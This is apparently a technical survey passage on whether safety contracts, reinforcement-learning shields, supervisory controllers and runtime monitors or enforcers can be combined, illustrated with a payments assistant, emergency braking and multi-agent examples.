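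When the language cannot express an exact composition or quotient, Pacti returns an approximation that is wrong only in a safe direction. It loosens compositions, because the exact composition is the strictest contract that the combined system is sure to meet, and the system also meets any looser one. It tightens quotients, because the exact quotient is the loosest contract that works for the missing component, and any stricter one works too.

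In a small example, two components are connected in series. The first accepts inputs up to 2, the second accepts inputs up to 1, and neither produces an output larger than its input. Pacti's composed contract accepts inputs up to 1 and guarantees that the final output is no larger than the original input. The contract omits the signal between the components.

Checking refinement does not require complement. The contract (a, g) refines (a′, g′) exactly when a′ implies a, and g ∧ a′ implies g′. If the assumptions and guarantees are written as linear inequalities, linear programming can test both conditions.

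Incer and colleagues also use the quotient to work out how accurate a self-driving car's learned object detector must be. The system's contract requires the car to meet its pedestrian safety rule with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), where d is the car's distance from a crosswalk, between 1 and 10. If the detector correctly recognises a share t ≥ 0.6 of pedestrians, the controller guarantees a probability of at least 1.58t − 0.622. This meets the contract when t ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d. The detector must therefore recognise about 96% of pedestrians at distance 1. Beyond a distance of about 7, the controller's 60% minimum is the stricter requirement.

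### Contracts over time

Narter and colleagues extended Pacti to contracts in the LTL fragment GR(1). In their contracts, an assumption or guarantee combines a condition on the start, a condition that always holds, and conditions that hold infinitely often. Each condition can look only a fixed number of steps ahead. Formulas of this form are closed under "and" but not under "not", since the negation of "infinitely often φ" is "eventually always ¬φ", which does not have this form.

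Hiding variables can also lead out of the fragment. Consider the requirement that, for every possible p,

GF p → GF(p ∧ s)

Requiring every p that occurs infinitely often to coincide with s infinitely often is equivalent to FG s, which means that s eventually holds forever. If s eventually holds forever, every such p coincides with s infinitely often. If s fails infinitely often, let p be true exactly when s is false. Then p occurs infinitely often but never together with s.

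The extended tool returns a relaxation of the exact composition and a refinement of the exact quotient, as Pacti does for inequalities. Merging is exact because it only joins lists with "and" and hides no variables.

Narter and colleagues tested their variable-hiding procedures on random problems and found no unsound results in 16,000 classifications. On nontrivial problems, the relaxations were exact in 78.6% of cases, but the refinements were exact in only 35.3%. The procedures analyze the parts of a contract separately and over a limited number of steps, so they can miss solutions that GR(1) can express.

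For example, suppose a hidden variable p is true at the start and afterwards equals the previous value of q. A component must keep s equal to p. Stated without p, the exact requirement is that s is true at the start and afterwards equals the previous value of q. The refinement procedure instead returns "false", which no component can satisfy. This result doesn't show that the component is impossible to build.

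Eliminating variables exactly can be slow. On one family of problems, Spot, a tool that does this using Büchi automata, took 1.1 seconds with four "infinitely often" requirements, 62 seconds with five, and more than 300 seconds with six. The approximate procedure took less than 0.4 seconds even with eight. But it was slower than Spot when there were many variables to eliminate. With seven, it took 137 seconds, while Spot took 7.8.

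### An emergency-braking system

Narter and colleagues' main example is a car with automated emergency braking. A supervisor observes the distance d to an obstacle, chooses whether the car should move, slow down or stop, and sends a speed command u. The vehicle guarantees that its next speed is within 0.5 metres per second of the command. A third component predicts the remaining distance after one second.

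The supervisor assumes an urgent condition at distances up to 10 metres, a warning between 10 and 15 metres, and a clear road beyond that. On a clear road it commands the car to move at a speed that can be as low as d/10 metres per second, where d is the distance in metres. The vehicle assumes that any command to move is at least 2 metres per second, so the supervisor can break this assumption at 16 metres by sending 1.6.

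Composition reveals this mismatch by adding an assumption that is in neither component's contract, namely that the obstacle is at least 20 metres away whenever the road is clear. Since the supervisor also assumes that the road is clear at every distance above 15 metres, the composed contract applies only if the distance is never between 15 and 20 metres. A car driving towards a stationary obstacle has to pass through that range. The composed contract is expressible and Pacti can compute it, but its assumption is unrealistic, so the engineers would still have to change one of the components.

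The paper also uses the quotient to derive the supervisor's contract from the vehicle's contract and a target for the whole car. The target requires the next speed to be at most d − 1, which leaves one metre of clearance after a second. Because the vehicle may exceed its command by 0.5, the supervisor must keep its command u at or below d − 1.5. On a clear road, the target also requires the car to reach at least 1.5 metres per second infinitely often, so the supervisor must command at least 2 infinitely often.

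Pacti confirmed that the existing supervisor meets this contract when the target's assumptions hold. Those assumptions include the 20-metre condition, so the gap between 15 and 20 metres remains. Computing the quotient and the composition of all three components took a median of 0.93 seconds.

Approximation also makes a failed check inconclusive, since the exact composition might still meet the target when the relaxed one doesn't. A successful check is reliable because the exact composition is stricter than the relaxed one. The tool's refinement check for GR(1) is incomplete too, so a failure means only that the tool found no proof.

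### Combining capabilities

Combining agents' capabilities is different from combining the rules they must obey. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) represents an AI system by its capabilities and by rules for gaining new ones. A set of capabilities is safe if no forbidden capability follows from it.

His counterexample has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f. Anyone who has both u₁ and u₂ gains f, which is forbidden. The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe, but their union is not. For instance, one agent may be able to read customer records and another to send messages to outsiders. Together they can leak the records.

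Safe sets of capabilities are closed under intersection, because removing capabilities never makes a safe set unsafe. They are not closed under union, but the union of two safe sets can be unsafe only if some capability depends on at least two others at once. If every capability follows from a single other one, anything reachable from the union is already reachable from one of the two sets.

Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers already knew of this effect. To show that it matters for AI agents, he examined 900 recorded runs in which agents used several tools and found such joint dependencies in 42.6% of them. The figure does not measure how often a combination is dangerous.

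Testing a particular combination is easy. An algorithm adds every capability that follows from the pooled set, in time linear in the size of the rules, and checks whether a forbidden one appears. A company that often regroups its agents could instead store all the minimal unsafe sets and check whether a new group contains one. Spera states that deciding whether a given set is minimal and unsafe is coNP-complete, but it can be done in polynomial time by testing the set itself, then testing it again with each element removed in turn. However, there can be exponentially many minimal unsafe sets to store.

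Adding a rule removes traces from the set a system is allowed to produce. Adding a capability enlarges the set it can produce, and two agents working together can produce traces that neither could alone, because one can use what the other supplies.

Contracts make this dependence explicit. The first agent guarantees ¬f only assuming that nobody supplies u₂, and the second only assuming that nobody supplies u₁. Their composition guarantees (¬u₂ → ¬f) ∧ (¬u₁ → ¬f), which does not rule out f when both capabilities are present.

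## Can shields for reinforcement learning be combined?

A shield lets a learning agent take only actions after which it can still stay safe. Suppose the bank and a payment network each supply a shield for the payments assistant. An engineer could combine them by allowing only the actions that both shields allow. The assistant would then never take an action that breaks either rule, but it could reach a state in which the combined shield allows no action. To avoid this, the engineer generally has to compute a new shield from both rules together.

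### Building a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a shield in four steps:

1. Write the safety rule as a deterministic automaton in which every violation leads to an unsafe state.
2. Model the environment as a second automaton. It describes which observations can follow which actions, but not how likely they are, and it has to include everything the real environment might do.
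3. Treat the two automata as a game. In each round the environment chooses an observation, and then the agent chooses an action. The agent wins if it never reaches an unsafe state.
4. Compute the winning region, which is the set of states from which the agent can win whatever the environment does. Start with all safe states, remove each state where some observation leaves the agent with no action that stays in the set, and repeat until no such state remains.

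The shield allows exactly the actions that keep the agent in the winning region. Every state in that region has at least one such action, because step 4 removed the states without one.

One of their examples is a water tank whose level must stay between 1 and 99 litres. An open valve adds one or two litres per second, and consumers draw off at most one. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at two litres per second could take the level from 94 to 100.

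Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, define the most permissive shield as the one that allows the largest set of actions in each state. This shield exists because the shields for a single safety requirement are closed under union. If a shield allows an action in a winning state, that action can lead only to winning states, since the shield has to keep the agent safe afterwards. A shield that allows every action allowed by any of these shields therefore also keeps the agent in winning states.

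Shields are not closed under intersection, even when they enforce the same requirement. If actions a and b are both safe in some state, one shield may allow only a and another only b, so their intersection allows neither. Using most permissive shields removes this problem, but not the one that arises with two requirements.

### A dead end

Suppose a customer who has not authenticated submits a payment order. In this state, r, the assistant can accept or decline. Accepting leads to state s, where the assistant must immediately either execute the order (action a) or cancel it (action b). The bank forbids transfers before authentication, and the payment network forbids cancelling an accepted order. The table shows the most permissive shield for each rule, the intersection of these two shields, and the shield computed from both rules together.

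| State and action | Bank's shield | Network's shield | Intersection | Joint shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r: accept | allows | allows | allows | forbids |
| r: decline | allows | allows | allows | allows |
| s: execute (a) | forbids | allows | forbids | never reaches s |
| s: cancel (b) | allows | forbids | forbids | never reaches s |

The bank's shield allows acceptance because the assistant can still cancel, and the network's shield allows it because the assistant can still execute. The intersection of the two shields also allows acceptance, but then leaves the assistant with no allowed action. The joint shield forbids acceptance, although neither party's shield does.

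The water tank has the same problem if different people write the rules about overflow and valve wear. A shield for the overflow rule alone allows opening the valve at 97 litres, because the agent could close it a second later. A shield for the wear rule alone allows opening it at any level. If the agent opens the valve at 97 litres and the level rises to 99, the overflow shield requires closing the valve, but the wear shield requires leaving it open. The limit of 93 litres follows only from both rules together.

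Two most permissive shields still give a useful starting point. Let W₁ and W₂ be their winning regions, described over a common set of states. Applying the removal procedure from step 4 to W₁ ∩ W₂ leaves the joint winning region. The procedure never removes a state from which the agent can obey both rules, because such a state always has an action that leads only to states of the same kind. In the payments example, the procedure removes s, so accepting in r no longer keeps the agent in the set.

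If the procedure removes nothing, the intersection was already the most permissive joint shield, so an engineer can use the procedure to test whether two shields combine safely. But the common set of states has to track both rules, so its size can multiply with each added rule. If the procedure removes the agent's starting state, the merged rule is unrealizable.

### Supervisory control

Control engineers have studied the same problem for systems such as production lines. Ramadge and Wonham survey supervisory control theory in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*. In this theory, a system called the plant generates events, and a supervisor can disable only some of them, called the controllable events.

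Let L be the set of finite event sequences that the plant can generate, and let K be the set of sequences that count as complete and acceptable under a rule. K̄ is the set of all prefixes of sequences in K. *Controllable Sublanguages*, a software documentation page from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, defines K as controllable if enforcing it never requires preventing an uncontrollable event. Formally, if s is in K̄, σ is an uncontrollable event and sσ is in L, then sσ must also be in K̄.

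Three closure facts follow:

- Any union of controllable languages is controllable. A prefix of a sequence in the union is a prefix in one of the languages, and that language already allows for the uncontrollable event.
- Any intersection of prefix-closed controllable languages is controllable, where prefix-closed means that a language contains every prefix of its members. If s belongs to all the languages, so does sσ.
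- The intersection of two controllable languages that are not prefix-closed may not be controllable. It is controllable if the languages are non-conflicting, meaning that every prefix they share extends to a complete sequence they share. In symbols, K̄₁ ∩ K̄₂ must equal the set of prefixes of K₁ ∩ K₂.

In the payments example, the bank counts a session as complete if it is empty or consists of "accept, cancel". The network counts it as complete if it is empty or consists of "accept, execute". Only the empty session is complete for both. The two languages conflict because "accept" begins a complete session in each language but no session that is complete in both. If the assistant can refuse orders, a supervisor for the joint rule disables "accept". If customers' orders take effect without the assistant's consent, "accept" is uncontrollable, and the intersection of the two languages is not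 controllable even though each language is.

The result for prefix-closed languages doesn't guarantee that shields can be intersected, because it allows the system to stop. If the parties also accept unfinished sessions, their languages share the sequence "accept", after which nothing happens. This outcome is controllable, but it leaves the assistant in s, where it has to act.

In *Modular supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, Wonham and Ramadge determine when engineers can build a supervisor in modules if legal behaviour is the intersection of several restrictions. When modules conflict, engineers can compute one supervisor from the combined restrictions. The union property helps because it guarantees that every language has a largest controllable part. In *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, Wonham and Ramadge compute this part for regular languages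 by applying an operator repeatedly until the language stops changing. For learning agents, the counterpart of the largest controllable part is the most permissive shield.

Another option is to keep the separate supervisors and add a component that prevents them from blocking one another. Hill, Tilbury and Lafortune give requirements for such "coordinating filters" and compute the filters from a reduced model that preserves the conflicts. The supervisors and filters together are safe and never block.

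### Why liveness rules have no most permissive strategy

Suppose the regulator's liveness rule requires the assistant to log a transfer eventually, and at each step the assistant can either log it or wait. For every number n, the strategy "wait at most n steps, then log" obeys the rule. A combined strategy that allowed everything these strategies allow would have to permit waiting at every step, so the assistant could wait forever and break the rule.

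Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) prove in *Permissive strategies* that this obstacle is general. Every safety game has a largest winning strategy, which is to stay in the winning region. If any other game has a largest winning strategy, it must also be to stay in the winning region, so the game is essentially a safety game.

The proof starts from the assumption that some infinite path stays among winning states but breaks the rule. For each finite prefix of this path, the agent has a winning strategy that follows the prefix and then switches to a strategy already known to win. A strategy that includes all of these must allow every prefix, and therefore the whole path, which loses.

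Bernet and colleagues propose a weaker goal, a strategy that allows everything that any memoryless winning strategy allows. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state. They find such a strategy by adding counters to the game. The counters record how often the agent passes through undesirable states without reaching a sufficiently good one. A state becomes unsafe when a counter exceeds its limit. The result is a safety game, so the shield construction applies again.

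For the regulator's rule, the counter sets a deadline for the log entry. Deadlines make rules easier to combine, but they can create conflicts. If the deadline is three steps and another party's rule freezes the log for five, no joint shield exists. The assistant could still obey the original rule by logging after the freeze.

Another approach, used in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011), compares strategies by the average number or weight of the transitions they block. This makes it possible to look for a best strategy even when no strategy includes all the others.

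### Strategy templates

A shield that lists the allowed actions for each state can't express "wait as long as you like, but not forever". Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, replace such lists with three kinds of conditions on an agent's moves:

- The agent must never take an unsafe move.
- The agent may take a co-live move only finitely often.
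- A live group is a set of moves. If the agent visits the starting states of these moves infinitely often, it must take some move in the group infinitely often.

The template for the regulator's rule contains one live group, whose only move is logging the outstanding transfer. The template sets no deadline, so it leaves more room for other parties' rules than a fixed waiting time would.

To merge several rules, the algorithm computes a template for each and pools their conditions. It then checks that every state still has a move that is neither unsafe nor co-live, and that each live group with moves from a state has at least one such move there. If both checks succeed, the agent can obey all the rules by alternating between the remaining moves. If either fails, the algorithm also requires the agent to eventually stop visiting the problematic states, and recomputes the templates.

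This method always returns a correct strategy or none, but it can miss solutions. In one example, the first rule lets the agent visit state b only finitely often. The second requires it to either visit b infinitely often or eventually remain in state a. Staying in a forever satisfies both rules. However, the template for the second rule puts the moves towards b in a live group, while the template for the first makes the same moves co-live. The algorithm treats this as a conflict and classifies every state as losing, although the agent can win from all of them.

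Such failures didn't occur in tests on more than 1,400 games adapted from a synthesis competition. When the rules arrived one at a time, the template tool took 91 milliseconds on average, compared with 208 for a solver that never misses solutions. When all the rules were available from the start, the template tool was slower than the solver on average but faster on about 90% of the games. But the added rules were random, so these results don't show how often rules from real stakeholders would conflict.

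*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) turns templates into shields for agents that have finished learning. Such an agent assigns a probability to each action. The shield sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and lowers that of co-live actions each time the agent takes them. If the agent keeps visiting the starting states of a live group without taking any of its actions, the shield gradually raises the probability of those actions. A parameter γ controls how fast these changes happen.

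Suppose the assistant logs an outstanding transfer with probability 0.02 and otherwise waits, and γ is 0.1. After five visits without logging, the weight of logging is 0.02 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.52, while the weight of waiting is still 0.98. Dividing by their sum gives logging a probability of about 35%. The shield also removes any action whose probability falls to a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10%, it removes waiting after 88 visits, so the assistant is certain to log by then.

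A user can add rules while the agent runs, and the shield then combines the new template with the old ones. The guarantee holds only if the agent is in the combined winning region at the time of the update. Anand and colleagues point out that most robots can meet this condition for new liveness rules because they can retrace their steps. A payments assistant often can't meet it, because it may be unable to recall a transfer.

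The experiment tested the shield on 383 randomly generated grids, where a robot earned rewards in one area and had to keep returning to another. At similar average rewards, the shielded robot returned far more often than one that only made its choices more random. Raising γ increased the number of returns but reduced the reward. The tools for the most closely related shields weren't accessible, so the experiment doesn't show whether this shield outperforms those shields.

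### Shields for several agents

The time needed to compute a shield grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system. Brorholt and colleagues therefore compute a separate shield for each agent, using only what that agent can observe.

Suppose two payment agents share a budget of 500 euros. Each pays either 0 or 300 euros and can't see what the other does. If each shield allows a payment whenever the total could stay within budget, both agents may pay 300 and exceed it. To prevent this, each shield must allow a payment only if the total stays within budget whatever the other agent pays. This is safe, but neither agent can then pay anything.

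To avoid this excessive strictness, Brorholt and colleagues let one agent rely on another's guarantee, much as in an assume-guarantee contract. If the first agent guarantees that it will pay nothing, the second can safely pay 300. The agents have a fixed order, and each may rely only on guarantees from earlier agents, which rules out circular guarantees.

The paper's main experiment concerns a line of cars in which every car except the first has to stay less than 200 metres behind the car in front without hitting it. No car with another behind it can guarantee this alone, because a collision from behind would stop it and it could no longer control its distance to the car in front. The rearmost car has nothing behind it, so its shield can guarantee that it won't hit the car in front. That car's shield relies on this guarantee to make its own, and so on up the line.

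The theorem behind this method guarantees that the combined shield is safe if it exists. It exists if the individual shields together allow at least one joint action in every state. This condition always holds in the line of cars because each shield restricts only its own car's acceleration, so any accelerations that the individual shields allow can be combined. The payments example reaches a dead end because two shields restrict the same agent's action.

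With three cars, the computation of a single shield for the whole system was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. When the maximum distance was reduced to 50 metres, it finished in 78 minutes, whereas the separate shields took 3 seconds. At the full 200 metres, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds to compute, and the other cars in a line of ten could reuse it.

The separate shields can forbid actions that a shared shield would allow, because a shared shield can coordinate the cars. Brorholt and colleagues also trained the ten cars to keep their distances short, and scored them so that lower was better. With separate shields, the best score was 26,435, and the evaluation found no safety violations. A standard multi-agent learning method without shields reached 16,854, but its cars followed each other so closely that they risked crashing.

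The second experiment used a chemical plant with ten production units, each controlled by its own agent. One unit had to supply a consumer without running empty, but its external supplier couldn't always meet the demand. The unit's shield therefore had to rely on other units not running empty either. Computing all the shields took less than a second. In both experiments, the researchers had to choose the guarantees by hand.

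### Shields for agents with limited observations

An agent that can't observe its exact state may have no most permissive shield. Suppose a gate controls two payment channels but can't observe which payments go through. Each channel may send 300 euros, and the limit is again 500. The gate can safely open either channel, but not both. Neither of these two safe strategies includes the other, and their union is unsafe.

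*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides a large environment into parts and computes a shield for each. The agent keeps track of all the states it might be in. It may take an action only if every part's shield allows that action for the possible states in that part.

An agent using the combined shield provably never enters a forbidden state, provided that the model includes every transition that can really occur. The proof doesn't show that the shields always have an allowed action in common. Suppose an agent near a boundary can't tell whether it is in state x in one part of the environment or state y in the next. If only "left" is safe in x and only "right" is safe in y, the combined shield allows neither. A shield for the whole environment would have kept the agent from becoming uncertain between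 x and y.

The table gives some of the computation times from their experiments. The first task is a maze with traps. In the second, a rover has to manage its fuel, and in the last two, the agent evades or intercepts a robot. The numbers in brackets set the size of each task.

| Task | States in the whole model | One shield | Shields for parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle (6) | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
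| Obstacle (10) | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Refuel (10,12) | 1,201 | 816 s | 150 s |
| Refuel (16,18) | 4,609 | timed out | 860 s |
| Evade (8,2) | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercept (10,1) | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercept (16,1) | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 s |

Carr and colleagues describe this as a gain of two orders of magnitude in the size of the environment, but their published state counts support a smaller gain. Depending on the task, the largest model of known size that they handled in parts has about 1.6 to 5 times as many states as the largest they handled whole. For a still larger version of Evade, they computed the shields for the parts but couldn't build the whole model in time.

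Agents without a shield violated the safety rule 3,153 times on average during training, while agents with one shield or with shields for the parts never did. During training, 90% of runs succeeded with one shield, 75% with shields for the parts and 25% without a shield. After training, agents with either kind of shielding succeeded in 95% of runs. Dead ends don't show up in the violation count, because an agent with no allowed action doesn't enter a forbidden state.

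## Can runtime monitors and enforcers be combined?

A shield needs a model of everything the environment might do, which engineers often don't have for a language-model agent. A monitor needs only a rule and the trace so far. It reports "satisfied" if every infinite continuation of that trace obeys the rule, "violated" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise. An enforcer also changes what the system does. Monitors can always run side by side, although a single monitor for the merged rule may detect more than they do. Enforcers are harder to combine because one can undo another's changes.

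### When a monitor can reach a verdict

A property is monitorable if every finite prefix has some finite continuation after which the monitor reports "satisfied" or "violated". The bank's rule, "no transfer before authentication", is monitorable because any undecided prefix can be followed by an authentication, which satisfies the rule permanently, or by an unauthenticated transfer, which violates it. The regulator's rule, "every transfer is eventually logged", is not monitorable because no finite prefix determines whether it holds. Andreas Bauer notes that all obligation properties are monitorable, including all safety properties and their complements.

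This definition requires only that a verdict remain possible. The merged rule of the bank, the regulator and the customer is monitorable even though the regulator's rule is not. After any prefix, a revocation followed by a message would violate the customer's part. A monitor for the merged rule still can't detect that a log entry will never come. Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz (2015), in *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata*, point out that any property that forbids some kind of step outright is monitorable, however complicated its other requirements are. A three-state monitor can wait for the forbidden step, but it reveals almost nothing about the rest of the rule.

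A monitor for a rule can need far fewer states than the rule's complement. Diekert and colleagues show that for a monitorable rule given as a Büchi automaton with n states, a monitor needs at most 2ⁿ states, or 1,024 when n is ten. The monitor tracks the set of states the automaton could be in. It reports "violated" if that set is empty, and "satisfied" if the automaton would accept every continuation from that set.

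Testing whether a rule is monitorable takes polynomial time if the rule is given as a deterministic Büchi automaton and is PSPACE-complete if the automaton is nondeterministic. Bauer placed the test for LTL formulas in PSPACE, but his proof assumed that PSPACE is enough to test whether a formula expresses a liveness property. Diekert and colleagues showed that this liveness test is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can need exponential memory. They could place the monitorability test for LTL formulas only between PSPACE and EXPSPACE.

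### Merging monitorable properties

Monitorable properties are closed under "and", "or" and "not", so they form a Boolean algebra. *The Complexity of Being Monitorable* (Camerlo and Dagnino, 2026) describes these properties by their boundaries. A property's boundary is the set of traces on which a monitor never reaches a verdict, because every prefix has both a continuation that satisfies the property and one that violates it. An open set is any union of sets that each contain all infinite traces beginning with some finite prefix u. A property is monitorable exactly when its boundary contains no open set other than the empty one. If the boundary contained every trace beginning with u, no continuation of u could ever produce a verdict.

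A property and its complement have the same boundary, since complementing only swaps "satisfied" and "violated". Closure under "and" holds because any finite prefix can be extended until P is settled, and then further until Q is settled as well. This also settles P ∩ Q, so its boundary can't contain every trace that begins with the original prefix. Closure under "or" follows from closure under "and" and "not".

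The argument fails when infinitely many properties are combined, because the continuation that settles all of them may never end. For each number n, "no transfer after step n" is a safety property and therefore monitorable. The union of these properties over all n is "only finitely many transfers", which no finite prefix can settle. Camerlo and Dagnino give a similar example with the rational numbers, where each individual point is monitorable but some sets of points are not.

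Infinite intersections do not preserve monitorability either. A regulator might require, for each n, that a log entry appear after step n. Each requirement is monitorable, but together they require infinitely many log entries, and that property is not monitorable.

Some properties, such as "infinitely many transfers", are not even countable unions of monitorable ones. Camerlo and Dagnino cite a theorem that a property of infinite traces is monitorable if it is both a countable union and a countable intersection of monitorable properties. If "infinitely many transfers" were a countable union of monitorable properties, its complement, "only finitely many transfers", would be a countable intersection of them. The complement is also a countable union of monitorable properties, so it would be monitorable, which it isn't.

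Camerlo and Dagnino mainly study how complicated the test for monitorability is in countable spaces, such as the set of all finite traces. If a countable list of basic observations generates all the open sets, the test needs only three alternating quantifiers: for every observation, there is a sharper one whose points all lie inside the property or all lie outside it. They also construct a countable space that has no such list and where no finite number of alternating quantifiers is enough. For sessions that may end at any time, "the session ends with a log entry" is not monitorable, because the next step can always change the answer.

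### Monitoring deadlines

Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) define monitorability differently in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*. They call a rule violation-monitorable if some monitor detects every violation, satisfaction-monitorable if some monitor detects every satisfaction, and monitorable if it is either or both.

Under this definition, monitorable rules are not closed under "and". A monitor can detect every satisfaction of "somebody eventually authenticates" and every violation of "nothing is sent after revocation". When the two rules are joined with "and", it can't detect every violation, because it can't confirm that nobody will ever authenticate. It also can't detect every satisfaction, because it can't confirm that no message will ever follow a revocation. Under the earlier definition the combined rule is monitorable, because a message after revocation would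 violate it.

For metric temporal logic, Amara and colleagues give a test that needs only the formula. It counts the negations above each "until" that has no time limit. If all these counts are odd, the formula is violation-monitorable, and if all are even, it is satisfaction-monitorable. "Every transfer is logged within 3 seconds" expands to

¬(true U ¬(transfer → F_[0,3] log))

The formula's only unlimited "until" has one negation above it, so a monitor can detect every violation. Without the deadline, "eventually log" becomes a second unlimited "until" with two negations above it, and the formula fits neither pattern.

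Joining two violation-monitorable formulas with "and" adds no negations, and joining them with "or" adds two, so the result still passes the test for violations. Stakeholders who write only violation-monitorable deadlines can therefore combine them using "and" and "or". Applying "not" adds one negation and turns a violation-monitorable formula into a satisfaction-monitorable one. Amara and colleagues also define a more expressive timed logic that is closed under complement, identify its largest monitorable fragments, and provide tools that translate formulas into monitors.

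### Combining verdicts

Suppose a company has a monitor for each of two rules and wants a verdict on the merged rule. The obvious method reports "violated" if either monitor does, "satisfied" if both do, and "undecided" otherwise. Its "violated" and "satisfied" verdicts are always correct, but it can miss violations. If one rule is "eventually a" and the other is "never a", both monitors start at "undecided". No trace satisfies both rules, so a monitor for the merged rule reports "violated" before the first step. If a never happens, the separate monitors stay undecided forever.

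The same thing can happen mid-session. In the earlier example, where log entries to an outside auditor count as sends, the rules conflict if a revocation arrives after a transfer but before its log entry.

| Latest step | Customer's monitor | Regulator's monitor | Combined verdicts | Monitor for the merged rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transfer | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| revoke | undecided | undecided | undecided | violated |
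| log | violated | undecided | violated | violated |

If the assistant never writes the entry, the last row never occurs and the combined verdict remains "undecided".

When monitors for rules P and Q are combined to check P ∩ Q, only the verdict "violated" can come late. "Satisfied" is always on time, because a prefix guarantees P ∩ Q exactly when it guarantees both P and Q. If both rules are safety properties, "violated" comes eventually, because every trace that breaks P ∩ Q has a finite prefix that already breaks P or Q. If the rules concern different facts that can vary independently, "violated" comes on time, because when each rule still has an acceptable continuation, those continuations can occur together.

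In other cases the company needs a joint monitor. An algorithm first tests, for each combination of states of the rules' automata, whether any trace from there obeys all the rules. The monitor then runs the automata side by side.

### Enforcers that halt or delay a program

Fred Schneider showed that enforcers can enforce only safety properties if they work by halting a program when its next action would break a rule. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker set two standards for enforcers. A sound enforcer always produces output that obeys the rule. If a trace already obeys the rule, a transparent enforcer outputs that trace or an equivalent one.

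Because programs may stop, their properties contain finite traces as well as infinite ones. If a finite trace breaks a rule but a longer trace that begins with it obeys the rule, a sound halting enforcer has to stop the program before it completes the short trace, which also blocks the longer one. Halting enforcers can therefore enforce only rules whose violations are permanent. Ligatti and colleagues found one computable safety property that no enforcer can enforce, which is the property that forbids every trace, including the empty one.

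Edit automata can also suppress and insert actions, so they can hold actions back. For the regulator's rule, such an enforcer keeps each transfer in a buffer until its log entry arrives, then releases both. Ligatti and colleagues show that this works for every renewal property if the empty trace is valid and a program can decide whether any finite trace is valid. In a renewal property, an infinite trace is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are. The enforcer releases its buffer each time the trace so far is valid. If it does so infinitely often, it outputs the whole trace. Otherwise it outputs only the longest valid prefix.

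Every safety property is a renewal property. The regulator's rule is one too, if a finite trace counts as valid when every transfer in it has a log entry. *Runtime Enforcement Monitors* describes a systematic way to build enforcers from automata for safety, guarantee and obligation properties, and for response properties such as the regulator's rule.

Renewal properties are not closed under intersection. Let P contain all infinite traces and the finite traces of even length. Let Q contain all infinite traces, the finite traces of odd length and the empty trace. Every infinite trace has infinitely many prefixes of even length and infinitely many of odd length, so both are renewal properties. Their intersection contains all infinite traces but only one finite trace, the empty one. Each infinite trace therefore has only one prefix in the intersection, while a renewal property requires infinitely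 many.

If there are at least two kinds of action, no edit automaton can enforce this intersection exactly. To let an infinite trace through, the automaton has to output a first action after reading only finitely many actions. If the program stops there, the output is a finite, non-empty trace, which the intersection excludes. The automaton can't fix this by inserting actions forever, because it would then change valid traces that continue differently.

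Renewal properties are closed under union. If infinitely many prefixes of a trace lie in P ∪ Q, then infinitely many lie in P or infinitely many lie in Q, so the trace belongs to P or Q. Renewal properties are not closed under complement. For some renewal properties P, the complement contains no infinite trace, even though every infinite trace has infinitely many prefixes in the complement.

### Gates for irreversible tool calls

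Delaying an action only works if the program continues without its result. For example, an agent that waits for a receipt before it confirms a payment will never confirm one that is still in a buffer. The gates in Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* cannot delay a call or undo one they have allowed, so they can enforce only safety properties. His theorem also gives the converse, that a gate can be sound and transparent for any non-empty safety property whose acceptable prefixes its automaton can recognise.

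A transparent gate cannot enforce liveness rules because they are not safety properties. If a property is not a safety property, some trace breaks it even though every prefix of that trace has a continuation that obeys it. When an agent proposes the actions of this trace one at a time, the gate must allow each of them, because an acceptable continuation might follow. It therefore allows the whole trace.

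Ray's example is the rule "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". If the gate blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that was about to confirm. If it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, the rule is broken and the gate can't take the payment back. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by buffering the payment until the agent confirms. Letting a gate decide at random or replace one call with another doesn't enlarge the class of rules it can enforce.

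Enforcing a rule can be easier than analysing it. Ray calls a policy nontrivial if it forbids at least one finite behaviour, which is a basic property to check after writing a policy. No algorithm can decide whether a policy is nontrivial if policies may use two counters that can be incremented, decremented and tested for zero. Such a policy can simulate any two-counter program, one instruction per tool call, and forbid the call at which the program halts. The gate only has to simulate one instruction at a time, but deciding whether the policy ever blocks a call means deciding whether the program halts.

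Ray also describes a fragment in which the question is in PSPACE. Its counters only go up, and a policy may compare them with constants but not with one another. Policies may keep separate counters for each recipient, such as a running total of payments. Once a total exceeds the largest constant in the policy, its exact value no longer matters. Recipients don't affect one another, so analysing one of them is enough.

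The fragment covers policies that require authentication before access, cap spending per recipient or require silence after revocation. Joining such policies with "and" gives another policy in the fragment, because Ray includes finite combinations that reject a trace as soon as one component does. The fragment does not cover a rule that one recipient's total may never exceed another's.

### Enforcers in series

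When enforcers run in series, each one's output is the next one's input. Halting enforcers can run in any order because each passes on the longest prefix of its input that satisfies its own safety rule, and shortening that prefix can't break the rule. The final output is the longest prefix that satisfies all the rules. Unlike a shielded agent, the program is allowed to stop, so the enforcers don't need a next action that they all permit.

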